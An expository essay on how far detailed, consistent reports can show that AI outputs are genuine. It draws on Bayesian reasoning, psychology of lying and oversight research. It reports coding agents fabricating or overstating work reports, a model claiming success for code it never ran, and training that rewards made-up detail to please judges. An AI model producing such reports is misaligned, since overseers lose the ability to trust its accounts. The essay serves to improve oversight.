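# Richness of contextual detail as a signal of authenticity in AI oversight

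## Which artifacts overseers read, and what counts as detail

People and programs that oversee AI systems use richness of contextual detail as a cue to whether a text really comes from the events it describes. Overseers seldom watch a system at work. They decide afterward whether to rely on what it produced, mostly by reading reports of finished work, logs, citations, accounts of events, and the reasoning a model wrote on the way to its answer. Many of them treat an abundance of small details that fit together as a sign of authenticity, as people have long done with human testimony. This inference is less certain when the author may be a language model, which can write plausible details about anything.

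Suppose a developer asks an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by issuing commands on a computer, to repair some software. Software projects usually come with tests, short programs that run part of the code and check the result. The agent finishes with this report: "The test suite passes. I ran 214 tests in 38.6 seconds, skipping three; one failed at first because of a stale cache." (A cache stores earlier results and goes stale when the code changes.) The developer did not see the tests run, so what in the report could show that they did?

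An agent that had run the tests would have such facts. The Python testing tool pytest ends a run with a line such as "1 passed, 1 skipped in 0.12s", as pytest's *Basic patterns and examples* shows, and on request it prints the reason for each skipped test. It also keeps some state between runs and has an option to clear it, according to pytest's *How to re-run failed tests and maintain state between test runs*, so a cache problem is plausible. But an author who had read a few hundred test reports could write the same sentences without running anything. How strongly these details suggest that the agent ran the tests depends on how much more likely an agent that ran them is to report such details than one that did not.

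### Terms

An *artifact* is anything an overseer reads as evidence of what happened. Here it is the two-sentence report, but a log, a citation or a witness statement would also count. The *overseer* is the person or program that must decide whether to rely on the artifact, such as the developer, a second model that scores the agent's work, or another agent that later picks up the task with only the report to go on. An artifact is *genuine* if the event or process it appears to come from actually produced it. The report is genuine if the agent ran the tests and wrote down the outcome, even if it got a figure wrong. It is *fabricated* if it didn't come from such a run. Fabrication here doesn't require intent to deceive, so an agent that lost track of its work and filled in a likely number has fabricated that number.

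*Incidental detail* means particulars that the main claim does not need. The claim that the suite passes does not depend on the 38.6 seconds, the three skipped tests or the stale cache. *Detail density* is the number of distinct particulars per unit of text. The example has five (the number of tests, the duration, the skipped tests, the early failure and its cause) in 22 words, while "I ran the tests and they pass" has none. Another reader might count the failure and its cause as one particular, so a comparison of two artifacts means little unless it uses the same counting rule for both.

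*Internal consistency* is agreement among the parts of one artifact, or among several artifacts by the same author. If the agent writes elsewhere that 211 tests passed, the counts agree, because 211 passes and three skips make 214. If it writes that 214 passed and three more were skipped, the counts conflict. The early failure also implies at least two runs, and the 38.6 seconds should belong to one of them.

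But inconsistency does not prove fabrication. The pytest documentation prints the output of a real run in which three tests took 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 seconds, yet it gives the total time as 0.12 seconds, which is impossible even if the tests ran side by side. The project's build script inserted the false total, though a suspicious reader would conclude that somebody had made up the whole output. In *Merged in RonnyPfannschmidt/pytest/regendoc-upgrade (pull request #303)*, the pytest developer flub (2015) merged a rule into that script that replaces the total time in the closing line of each printed run with 0.12 seconds and leaves the times of single tests alone, presumably so that the pages would not change each time someone regenerated them.

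A *verifiable detail* is one that somebody can compare with a record or witness outside the artifact. The developer can check the figure of 214 tests by counting the tests in the project. The time of 38.6 seconds is the most precise figure in the report, but it is harder to check because a second run would take a slightly different time, so the developer would need the saved output of the original run. The stale cache is the most lifelike detail and the hardest to check. Checking it may be impossible, since clearing the cache removes the evidence unless a log of the failed run survives.

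### What overseers do with these texts

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least weekly, 12 of them at the authors' own company, Microsoft. These developers rarely watched an agent in real time. They did most of their checking after it had finished, when they faced more unfamiliar code than they could comfortably read, so they relied on the agent's plan, its stated reasons, its summary of the changes and its test results. One had agents run the tests and show him the results because reviewing those was easier than going through the code. Another compared an agent's summary with its earlier reasoning and concluded that "it did the right thing based on what it said", which is a judgment only of internal consistency. A third gave the same prompt to two different agents and trusted matching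 answers more. That is a somewhat better check because the answers are produced separately, although two models can share a mistake.

The habits varied. One interviewee read and approved every line when the code belonged to a larger system, and several pointed out that reviewing test results instead of code works only if the tests are good. The sample was small and drawn mostly from one firm, so it shows that skilled users take such shortcuts but not how common they are.

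Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that a developer will often accept an agent's work after reading only its report, and that an agent that takes over later has no other account of what came before. Of the 435 reports they sampled, 37.24% contained at least one claim that was false or that the agent's own records did not support. Outside software, *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines the numbers in scientific papers that AI research agents wrote, and *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents given a set of files to review, whose final reports often concealed that they had left some of the files unopened.

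### Genuine, true and supporting

A developer who wonders whether to trust the test report is asking three questions that can have different answers: whether the report is genuine, whether its content is true, and whether it supports the conclusion the developer wants to draw.

An artifact can be genuine but false, as the pytest documentation is. Yang and colleagues describe a more ordinary case, in which an agent added four to-do files to the six already in a project and reported that 14 were now pending. The agent had created and saved the files but got the total wrong, and a recount corrected it.

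A fabricated artifact can also be true. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of coding agents that build other agents, the model GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the final version of its program produced the required output on both development cases. The delivered file differed from every version the model had run. It may well have worked, in which case the report was correct but still fabricated, because the model had never run that file.

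An agent can also cite a real log from a badly chosen test. In one conversation that Yang and colleagues analyzed, an agent rebuilt a plugin for the coding tool OpenCode and tested whether it would start. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, but it used a mock client, a stand-in for the services the plugin would meet in use, so the result was weak evidence about a normal start. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally. The user tried it immediately, and it hung. In another conversation, an agent ran a program that scans code for errors, kept only the output line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied.", and reported that everything was clean. The line is real, dense and precise. It records that a check took place, but the same program can print it alongside a list of errors, and a later check found an error. A third agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to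 a different branch from the one the user was waiting on, and reported "Done".

In each of these cases, an overseer could have proved that the cited result was genuine and still accepted a false conclusion. Detail mainly helps an overseer judge whether an artifact is genuine. Even if the 38.6 seconds and the stale cache convince the developer that the tests ran, the developer still has to find out whether the three skipped tests were the ones covering the repaired code.

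Archivists drew a similar line long before language models. Duranti, in *Reliability and Authenticity*, a paper she first gave in 1994, calls a record authentic when it is the document it claims to be, and reliable when a reader can treat it as the fact it is about. In her account, reliability depends on whether the record's form is complete, who may sign it, and how strictly a procedure governs its creation. Proving later that a record is authentic does not make it more reliable, so an electronic message that somebody dashed off under no procedure remains poor evidence of its subject even after an official has sealed and time-stamped it. (Duranti reserves "genuine" for records with truthful content; "genuine" as defined above is closer to her "authentic".) *The Long-Term Preservation of Authentic Electronic Records* draws the same distinction, between the trustworthiness of records as records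 and their trustworthiness as statements of fact.

Courts have found it hard to keep authenticity and truth separate. The US federal rule, *Rule 901. Authenticating or Identifying Evidence*, requires only enough evidence to support a finding that an item "is what the proponent claims it is". Yet one of its listed methods, Rule 901(b)(9), calls for proof that a process or system produces an accurate result, which is a question about truth. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, reviewed 19 federal opinions issued between January 2020 and April 2026 and found several that confused the two questions. In a dispute over Google Earth screenshots of a roof, a Louisiana court relied on an earlier appellate opinion under which the party offering such pictures would have to establish that Google Earth is reliable and accurate, which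 is much harder than showing that the screenshots came from Google Earth. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) treats the two problems separately for AI evidence. A court may face acknowledged AI output that is unreliable, or a deepfake, which is not authentic at all.

Whether a log is authentic is a separate question from whether its contents are accurate. An overseer who won't accept a log as authentic until its contents prove accurate will discard usable evidence. An overseer who assumes that an authentic log must be accurate will trust its errors and can end up with faulty software, such as a plugin that hangs.

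### How models and agents produce text

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities come from training, in which an algorithm adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model predicts a very large body of existing text well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives the example of a model that has learned from enough 19th-century romantic poetry to write new verse in that style. Test reports also have a style, so once the model has written "I ran 214 tests in", the next token is very likely to be a number, even if the text contains no real duration to copy.

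An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser. The connecting software, called scaffolding, works in a loop: the model writes a command, the scaffolding executes it and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. In the example, the model would write the command that starts the tests, and the testing tool would generate the line with the counts and the time. The scaffolding can save all these commands and results as an *execution transcript*. The model itself writes the *work report*, usually at the end, and nothing in this process ensures that it matches the transcript.

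Many current models also write a long *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train models to do this because working through intermediate steps improves their results on hard problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model that replied directly said a sugar cube, while a reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chose correctly. The trace consists of tokens like any other output. An overseer who reads it as a record of how the model reached its answer is treating it as an artifact, and may ask whether it is genuine, meaning whether those steps produced the answer or only accompanied it. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent misstated its own reasons perhaps 10% of the time, so confidently that he could not tell when.

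After the initial training on text, developers train models further with reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, each output receives a score, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a *judge*, meaning a person or another model that rates the output, or from a program that checks something definite, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Suppose a judge sees an agent's reports but not its transcripts, and prefers reports with counts, timings and a small mishap. Training will make such reports more common. The agent can produce these details by running the tests or by making them up, and the judge's scores don't favor running the tests.

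Overseers can therefore rely on the cue only if rich, consistent detail distinguishes genuine artifacts from fabricated ones, and still does so once training has rewarded their authors for supplying it.

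## How much a detail should change belief

The developer can use probability theory to answer their question about the test report exactly, if they can estimate how often genuine and fabricated reports give a precise duration. Suppose 80% of genuine reports and 20% of fabricated ones do, and that before reading the report the developer thinks it is equally likely to be genuine or fabricated. Out of 1,000 such reports, 400 of the 500 genuine ones and 100 of the 500 fabricated ones would give a duration. Since 400 of the 500 reports with a duration are genuine, the 38.6 seconds should raise the developer's confidence that the report is genuine from 50% to 80%. These percentages are illustrative, but the method works for any others.

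### Odds and likelihood ratios

This calculation is an instance of Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds. Write G for "the artifact is genuine", F for "the artifact is fabricated" and E for the evidence, here the presence of a duration. The probability of G given E, written P(G | E), equals P(E | G) × P(G) / P(E), and P(F | E) equals P(E | F) × P(F) / P(E). Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(E) and leaves:

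P(G | E) / P(F | E) = [P(G) / P(F)] × [P(E | G) / P(E | F)]

The odds after seeing the evidence (the posterior odds) equal the odds before seeing it (the prior odds) times the *likelihood ratio*. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the artifact is genuine, divided by its probability if the artifact is fabricated. In the example, the prior odds are 1 to 1 and the ratio is 80/20, or 4, so the posterior odds are 4 to 1, which is an 80% probability that the artifact is genuine.

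| What the developer observes | Probability if genuine | Probability if fabricated | Likelihood ratio | An even chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A duration, which fabricators seldom give | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| A duration, which fabricators give as often | 80% | 80% | 1 | 50% |
| A duration, which fabricators give more often | 80% | 95% | 0.84 | 46% |
| A test count that matches the project | 98% | 5% | 19.6 | 95% |
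| A test count that does not match | 2% | 95% | 0.02 | 2% |

If fabricated reports give durations as often as genuine ones, even a precise duration is no evidence that a report is genuine. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this in *What is Evidence?* with a machine that beeps for winning lottery numbers but also for losing ones.

If fabricators give a duration 95% of the time, including one counts slightly against a report, and omitting one counts in its favor. Only 5% of fabricated reports would omit the duration, compared with 20% of genuine reports, so the ratio for an omission is 20/5, or 4. With the original figures, it is 20/80, or one quarter. An overseer who learned from careless fabricators to distrust sparse reports will therefore judge wrongly when the fabricators are thorough.

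The prior odds matter as much as the ratio. A developer who starts out 90% sure that the agent ran the tests should be 97% sure after reading the duration, while one who starts at 10% should reach only 31%. For the same reason, anyone checking citations needs to know how often an author's references turn out to be invented.

A detail that the developer has checked can be much stronger evidence than one that merely appears in the text. Suppose a report states how many tests the project has, and the developer counts them and finds 214. Genuine reports would match that count about 98% of the time, since agents sometimes miscount, and a guess might match 5% of the time. A match would then be about 20 times as likely from a genuine report as from a guess. A mismatch would be even stronger evidence, since it would be nearly 48 times as likely from a guess as from a genuine report.

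But the 5% figure holds only if a fabricator has to guess. A fabricator could instead copy the count from pytest, which can list a project's tests without running them. If fabricators did this 90% of the time, the ratio would fall from 20 to 1.1. A match shows that the author had access to the fact, but not necessarily that they ran the tests. The best details to check are those an author could hardly have learned without running the tests, such as the duration in the saved output.

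### Adding up several details

Suppose the report also gives the number of skipped tests, a detail that likewise appears in 80% of genuine reports and 20% of fabricated ones. If the two details are independent, 320 of the 400 genuine reports that give a duration will also give the number of skipped tests, as will 20 of the 100 fabricated ones. The odds that the report is genuine become 320 to 20, or 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%.

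Multiplying ratios in this way soon gives absurd results. Ten details, each with a ratio of 4, would make the odds more than a million to one, and no developer should be that sure of anything from one paragraph. The error is assuming that the details are independent, which would mean that, among fabricated reports, those with a duration are no more likely than the others to mention skips (and the same among genuine ones). In practice, a fabricator who invents a duration probably invents the rest as well. If every fabricated report with a duration also gives the skips, the odds after both details are 320 to 100, a probability of 76%, which is lower than the 80% the developer had reached from the duration alone.

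The likelihood ratio for each further detail should compare how probable that detail is if the context is authentic with how probable it is if the context is not, given the details already seen in both cases. Once an overseer knows that an author writes in a detailed style, the tenth detail may add almost no evidence of authenticity.

### Why a less probable story can be more credible

A longer story has more ways to be wrong. The probability that A and B are both true cannot exceed the probability of either one, whether or not A and B are connected. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman call this the conjunction rule in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983).

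People often break the rule that two events together cannot be more probable than either one alone. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of participants, most of them professional analysts, how probable it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The forecasters therefore rated a suspension accompanied by an invasion as more than three times as probable as a suspension for any reason. A similar pair of questions gave 0.22% for a 30% drop in American oil consumption and 0.36% for the same drop with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

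Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge a story's probability partly by how coherent it is, and a plausible cause makes its effect easier to imagine. They warn that an attorney who fills in guesses about a motive or method may make a case more convincing by making it more coherent, although each guess can only lower the probability that the whole account is true. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky advises readers to consider each detail of a story separately and ask how anybody knows it.

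This seems to conflict with the odds rule, under which the 38.6 seconds made the developer more confident. But the probability of a story differs from the probability that a report of it is genuine. Suppose that a run of the tests has a 1 in 500 chance of taking any particular time, that fabricators pick times that look like real ones, and that genuine reports copy the time correctly in 98% of cases. The developer's probabilities are then:

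| Claim | Before any report | After a report with no duration | After a report giving 38.6 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ran the tests | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| The agent ran the tests, and they took 38.6 seconds | 0.1% | 0.04% | 78% |

The conjunction rule holds within each column, where the longer claim is always less probable. It doesn't apply between columns, because the developer in each column has seen different evidence. The long claim has a probability of 78% after the detailed report, while even the short claim has only 20% after the bare report. The extra content makes the claim less probable, but a report of that content is new evidence, and here it raises the probability far more than the extra content lowers it.

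A rare detail is also no reason to doubt a report. A real run has a 1 in 500 chance of taking 38.6 seconds, and a fabricator has the same chance of choosing that time, so the probabilities cancel in the likelihood ratio. A stale cache may be an unusual cause of failure, but the developer should count it against the report only if fabricators mention stale caches more often than genuine authors do.

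The forecasters had no such evidence, because the psychologists had made up the invasion and including it in a question gave no information about Poland. But the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built a model in which it makes sense to treat the scenario as a report from somebody who might know. In a simple version, a source is equally likely to be reliable, asserting only what is true, or unreliable, asserting any claim half the time regardless of the facts. Suppose one claim has a probability of 20% and an unrelated claim has a probability of 90%. If the source asserts only the unlikely claim, the probability of that claim rises to 43%. If it asserts both, the probability that both are true is 52%. Adding the likely claim makes the source look more reliable, which also makes the unlikely claim more probable.

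Jarvstad and Hahn (2011), in *Source Reliability and the Conjunction Fallacy*, tested the model and found very little evidence that it explains people's answers in the standard experiments. The model still describes well how padding can mislead an overseer. A report full of plausible, unremarkable details makes its author look dependable, which lends some credibility to the claim that matters. This inference is sound only if unreliable authors often get such details wrong or leave them out. If an unreliable source asserts likely claims 95% of the time, the 52% in the example drops to 41%, and the padded report is slightly less credible than the unlikely claim alone.

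Overseers can guard against the conjunction fallacy by counting cases. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage both were over 55 and had had one. The narrower group got the higher figure from 65% of respondents. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made this mistake. Imagining 1,000 reports, as in the duration example, applies the same remedy.

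### Consistency as evidence

The details in the test report also fit together. Philosophers have argued for decades over how much this kind of fit helps justify a belief.

C. I. Lewis (1946) called a set of reported facts "congruent" if each is more probable given all the others. He compared such facts to witnesses whose testimony proves little individually but can settle a case when it agrees. In Laurence BonJour's 1985 theory, a system of beliefs is more coherent if it is free of contradictions, its parts support one another in many ways, and it leaves few anomalies unexplained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* notes that larger systems tend to have more internal connections simply because they are larger, so it may be better to divide the number of connections by the number of beliefs. An overseer impressed by how many parts of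 a long report support one another should likewise adjust for the number of claims it makes.

A more serious objection is that any coherent story has equally coherent alternatives that contradict it. A report of 187 tests in 31.2 seconds, with two skipped and an early failure from a missing file, would be as coherent as the original. At most one of these reports can describe the run correctly, and a fabricator can choose any of the others. Most coherence theorists respond by giving a special role to beliefs that come fairly directly from experience.

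Lewis thought that agreement could build confidence only if each report had some credibility of its own, while BonJour thought that agreement among independent witnesses could be enough without it. Michael Huemer, Erik Olsson and Tomoji Shogenji later proved Lewis right, at least for witnesses who all assert the same thing, as Roche explains in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*. If each witness alone would leave a claim's probability unchanged, then any number of them testifying independently would also leave it unchanged. In terms of the odds rule, each witness has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the product of their ratios is also 1.

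A witness who is as likely to lie as to tell the truth can still provide evidence. Roche gives the example of a crime with ten equally likely suspects, in which several such witnesses name Smith without having spoken to one another. If Smith is guilty, each witness has a 50% chance of naming him. If he is innocent, only a liar would name him, and a liar has nine wrong names to choose from, so the chance is one half times one ninth, or about 5.6%. Each witness is therefore nine times as likely to name Smith if he is guilty as if he is innocent. One witness raises the probability of his guilt from 10% to 50%, and a second raises it to 90%. The testimony would be worthless only if a witness were nine times as likely to lie as to tell the truth.

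Witnesses who are each only slightly credible can together provide strong evidence if they really are independent. Twenty such witnesses, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, would raise the probability that Smith is guilty from 10% to 99.7%. Olsson also argues that witnesses must still be individually credible when they assert different facts that support one another, which is closer to how the details of a test report fit together.

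The witnesses' independence matters just as much. The proof assumes that once we know whether Smith did it, one witness's testimony doesn't help us predict another's. If there is an even chance that the second witness repeated the first, the second witness's ratio falls from 9 to 1.4, and the probability that Smith is guilty is 59% instead of 90%. This is one reason investigators question witnesses separately.

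The parts of a single report are much less independent than the accounts of witnesses who have compared notes, because one author wrote them all and knew what the earlier parts said when writing the later ones. Their agreement is evidence of authenticity only to the extent that fabricators fail to achieve it. If 95% of genuine reports and 90% of fabricated ones are internally consistent, consistency has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06 in favor of authenticity. A contradiction is more informative, with a ratio of 0.5, but is still far from proof of fabrication.

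It can also be unclear which of two artifacts is more consistent. In *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, Bovens and Hartmann define a measure of coherence for information from independent, partially reliable sources. The measure gives only a partial ordering, so some pairs of information sets have no coherence ranking. There may therefore be no single consistency score that an overseer could assign to every report.

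### Agreement that nobody arranged

Some agreement between sources is hard to plan. In *Horae Paulinae* (1790), the English clergyman William Paley compared Saint Paul's letters with the Acts of the Apostles and collected what he called undesigned coincidences, points where the two fit together indirectly and apparently by accident. In the first letter to the Corinthians, for example, Paul writes that he has sent Timothy to them, and later tells them how to receive him if he comes. Timothy had evidently set out before the letter and would arrive after it, which is odd unless he took an indirect route. Acts does not mention the letter, but in it Paul sends Timothy to Macedonia, which is not on the direct route to Corinth. Paley argued that a forger who wanted the texts to agree would have made the agreement obvious.

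The argument is good if neither author worked from the other's text, since a forger who had not seen the letter would have had no reason to send Timothy the long way round. It is much weaker if the author of Acts had read the letters. Selection is also a problem, because anyone who searches two long texts for hidden fits will find some by chance. The number of fits therefore means little unless we also count the places where the texts ought to fit and do not.

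Likewise, another mention of the stale cache elsewhere in the agent's report adds almost no evidence. An execution transcript showing a failed run, a command to clear the cache and then a successful run would be much better evidence, because the scaffolding records these events regardless of what the agent later writes.

Yudkowsky argues more generally in *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008) that every fact is causally linked to many others, so somebody who lies about one may have to lie about the next. A man who invents a business trip must also invent a client and a reason why nobody can telephone his boss. Liars tend to overlook some of these links. For example, a geologist might see at once that a pebble did not come from the beach where its owner claims to have found it.

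Yudkowsky grants that many lies are never discovered, but some readers of the essay replied that he still exaggerated the difficulty of lying, because people seldom check. The pebble was also a poor example. In *Dark Side Epistemology*, he reports that a geologist told him most driveway pebbles come from beaches, so an expert could not tell a driveway pebble from a beach pebble. The links between facts expose a fabrication only if they leave a visible difference and someone who knows what to look for examines it. A false duration of 38.6 seconds conflicts with any saved output of the test run, but with nothing else the developer is likely to notice.

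### What a detail costs its author

Whether fabricators include a detail depends partly on how hard it is for them to supply. The economist Michael Spence analyzed this kind of problem in a 1973 model of the job market. Some workers in the model produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2, and employers cannot tell them apart. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but each unit of it costs the more productive workers half a unit of value and the others a full unit. Suppose employers pay a wage of 2 to everyone with at least 1.5 units of education and a wage of 1 to everyone else. A more productive worker gets the education, because it raises their wage by 1 and costs 0.75. A less productive worker doesn't, because the same raise would cost 1.5. Employers can then tell the two groups apart by their education.

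The arrangement would fail if education cost every worker only half a unit, because they would all get educated and employers would learn nothing from it. A signal separates the two groups only if it costs one group less than the reward is worth and costs the other group more.

In the test report, an agent that ran the tests can copy the duration from the output with almost no effort. A human fabricator has to invent a believable figure, remember it, keep the rest of the story consistent with it and risk exposure. If that effort and risk outweigh the benefit of being believed, fabricators leave the detail out and its likelihood ratio is high. If inventing the detail takes no effort and carries no risk, everyone supplies it and the ratio falls to 1. Requiring longer and more detailed reports doesn't help then, because it adds to everyone's work without making fabrication any harder than honest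 reporting.

Checking can again make a false detail riskier to include than a true one, even if the developer checks only some of the reports. Suppose the developer looks up the duration in one report out of five, always recognizes a false one, and imposes a penalty ten times as large as the benefit of being believed. The average penalty for a false duration is then twice that benefit, while a true one still carries no penalty. This makes the detail informative even in the reports the developer doesn't check, provided that the fabricator knows about the checks and responds to the threat.

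### The limit for text alone

How well could an overseer do who never looks anything up, but knows exactly how often every possible text occurs among genuine artifacts and among fabricated ones? There is a strict limit. Any test of the text alone amounts to a list of texts to flag as fabricated. The test's true positive rate is the share of fabricated artifacts that are on the list, and its false positive rate is the share of genuine artifacts on it. The *total variation distance* between the two distributions is the largest difference between these shares that any list can produce:

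TV = max over lists A of |F(A) − G(A)| = ½ × the sum over all texts x of |F(x) − G(x)|

Here F(A) is the share of all fabricated artifacts that are on list A, G(A) is the same share for genuine artifacts, and F(x) and G(x) are the frequencies of a single text. By definition, the true positive rate cannot exceed the false positive rate by more than TV. The best list contains every text that is more common among fabricated artifacts than genuine ones, so its likelihood ratio is below 1. Randomizing the test doesn't help, because a randomized test only averages the results of several lists.

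Suppose genuine and fabricated reports differ only in that 80% of genuine ones and 95% of fabricated ones give a duration. The distance between the two distributions is then 0.15, so a test that wrongly flags 5% of genuine reports can catch at most 20% of fabricated ones. If the two kinds are equally common, no test can classify more than 57.5% of reports correctly. These limits hold for any judge, human or machine, who sees only the text. Real judges will usually do worse because they don't know the two distributions exactly.

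Even when the distance is small, an overseer may be able to identify some fabrications with certainty. If 15% of fabricated reports named a software version that has never existed, no genuine report did, and the two kinds were otherwise alike, the distance would again be 0.15. An overseer who recognized the false version could catch those fabrications without flagging any genuine reports, but couldn't tell the other 85% of fabrications from genuine reports.

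More text usually helps the checker. Suppose an agent either always runs the tests or never does, and the developer has several of its reports. Each report gives a duration with the frequencies above, independently of the others. With ten reports, the best rule is to flag an agent that gives a duration in at least nine. This catches 91% of fabricators but also flags 38% of honest agents. With fifty reports and a threshold of 45, the rule catches 96% of fabricators and flags 5% of honest agents. The total variation distance rises from 0.15 for one report to 0.54 for ten and 0.91 for fifty. A long artifact can help in the same way, because a small difference in habits becomes visible when it is repeated often enough. The gain is smaller when the details depend on one another, because they then provide fewer separate observations.

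But if honest and fabricated reports have the same distribution, the distance between the two distributions is zero at any length. If a fabricator gives a duration in 80% of reports, as honest agents do, an overseer can't detect it by this feature, however many reports the overseer reads. In the extreme case, an agent copies the output of a randomly chosen genuine run and presents it as the result of a new one. The copied text has exactly the distribution of genuine text, so an overseer can detect the substitution only by comparing the text with something outside it, such as the date or the current version of the code.

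### A conclusion that detail did not change

Even highly informative details have no effect on a reader who can explain all of them away. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of incidents in which models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, although a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic took the outputs that one model, Claude Mythos 5, had received and showed them one at a time to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of them likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognized signs that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions, and it often took those signs as proof of how elaborate the simulation was. If a simulation could imitate anything, realistic details would be as probable in it as in reality, so each would have a likelihood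 ratio of 1 and no number of them would change the model's initial assumption. Anthropic attributes the error to biased reasoning, including a tendency to persist with a chosen course of action.

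## Why people's true accounts tend to hold more detail

The strength of detail as evidence for an account depends on how often honest and dishonest authors supply it, which psychologists have measured in people for decades. On average, true accounts contain somewhat more detail than invented ones. Researchers offer two explanations for the difference, that honest speakers have more to remember and that liars say less than they could.

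### Remembering and holding back

The explanation from memory goes back to the German psychologist Udo Undeutsch, who proposed in 1967 that true accounts differ noticeably in content and quality from false ones. In 1981, Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye published a theory of *reality monitoring*, the process by which people decide whether they perceived something or imagined it. A perceived event enters memory through the senses, at a particular place and time, so the memory tends to keep sights, sounds, smells, positions and durations. A memory of something imagined tends to keep traces of the thinking that produced it. Gancedo, Fariña and colleagues (2021), in *Reality Monitoring*, describe how this theory and Undeutsch's proposal, now called the *Undeutsch hypothesis*, became the basis of most methods for assessing testimony.

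Johnson and Raye wrote about people who sincerely mistake imagination for memory. A liar knows that the event never happened and may add sights and times on purpose, as Nahari and Nisin (2019) point out in *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars*. But liars also have reasons to hold back, because inventing details takes effort, they have to remember what they invented, and somebody may check it.

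Two experiments that Vrij, Granhag and colleagues (2022) review in *Verbal Lie Detection* suggest that holding back is enough to make liars' accounts less detailed, even when they have real memories to describe. In one, honest and lying participants carried out the same mission, and the liars had to lie only about its purpose. The interviewer asked only what they had done, so the liars could answer truthfully, but they still gave fewer details. In the other, liars had to leave out one part of the mission. They gave fewer details even about the parts they reported truthfully, and said more often than honest participants that they had kept their story simple.

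Liars know that detail makes an account sound honest, but a false detail can expose them. Nahari and Nisin suggest that liars therefore give details that nobody can check.

### Turning an account into a score

A student might describe an afternoon like this: "I went out at about two and walked through the park, which smelled of cut grass. The path by the pond was flooded, so I turned back. At three I met my friend Anna outside the library and bought two coffees with my card. No, it was three coffees, because her brother had come. It must have been windy, because I had my scarf on."

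*Criteria-based content analysis* is a list of 19 features that are supposed to be more common in true statements. Günter Köhnken and Max Steller published it in English in the late 1980s, drawing on earlier work with children who had testified about sexual abuse. Liars supposedly find the first 13 features hard to invent, and they supposedly avoid most of the others, such as correcting themselves, because these sound suspicious. In the student's statement, a coder might tick six criteria: a logical structure, a fair quantity of details, a setting in time and place, an unexpected complication (the flooded path), a superfluous detail (the smell of grass) and a spontaneous correction (the third coffee). Some researchers rate each criterion on a scale or count its occurrences instead. In legal practice, experts also study the case file, conduct the interview themselves and consider what else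 could have affected the score, such as the speaker's age. Criminal courts in several Western European countries accept these experts' assessments as evidence.

In *reality monitoring* scoring, the coder counts sensory details, places and times. The student mentions one smell, three places (the park, the pond and the library) and two times, for a total of six. A coder who also counts visible objects, such as the scarf, will get a higher total. The student's inference about the wind is a "cognitive operation", which the theory associates with imagined events.

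The *verifiability approach* counts only details that an investigator could check, because a camera or document recorded them or an identifiable person witnessed them. Anna and the card payment could confirm the time and place of the meeting, but nobody could confirm the walk in the park. Two of the six details are therefore verifiable, a ratio of one third. The coder does not check the details, so a false detail counts as much as a true one if it is checkable.

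### How large the difference is

Meta-analyses pool the results of many studies and report an effect size, which is the gap between the average scores of true and false accounts, divided by the spread of scores among accounts. *Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA) reality criteria in adults* (Amado, Arce and colleagues, 2016) pooled 39 studies of content criteria. Gancedo and colleagues pooled 40 studies of reality monitoring. *The Verifiability Approach* (Palena, Caso and colleagues) pooled 20 comparisons of honest people with liars, covering 1,532 participants. The last column below gives each effect size as the chance that a random true account scores higher than a random false one, assuming that scores follow bell curves of equal width. A chance of 50% would mean no difference.

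| What the coder scores | Effect size | True account scores higher | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 content criteria together | 0.55 | 65% | Amado and colleagues |
| Quantity of details | 0.55 | 65% | Amado and colleagues |
| Times | 0.51 | 64% | Gancedo and colleagues |
| Verifiable details | 0.42 | 62% | Palena and colleagues |
| Sensory details | 0.36 | 60% | Gancedo and colleagues |
| Unexpected complications | 0.25 | 57% | Amado and colleagues |
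| Places | 0.25 | 57% | Gancedo and colleagues |
| Superfluous details | 0.14 | 54% | Amado and colleagues |

The number of details separates true accounts from false ones as well as the whole list of criteria does. Superfluous details, the category closest to incidental detail, are one of the weakest cues in the table, so a mention of the smell of cut grass is very weak evidence that an account is true, even if a listener finds it especially convincing.

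Effects also vary widely around these averages from study to study. After correcting for unreliable coding, Amado and colleagues estimate that 80% of true effects for the quantity of details lie between −0.60 and 2.03. The negative values mean that liars give more detail than honest people in some settings. Of the individual reality monitoring criteria, only details about time were more common in true accounts with any consistency.

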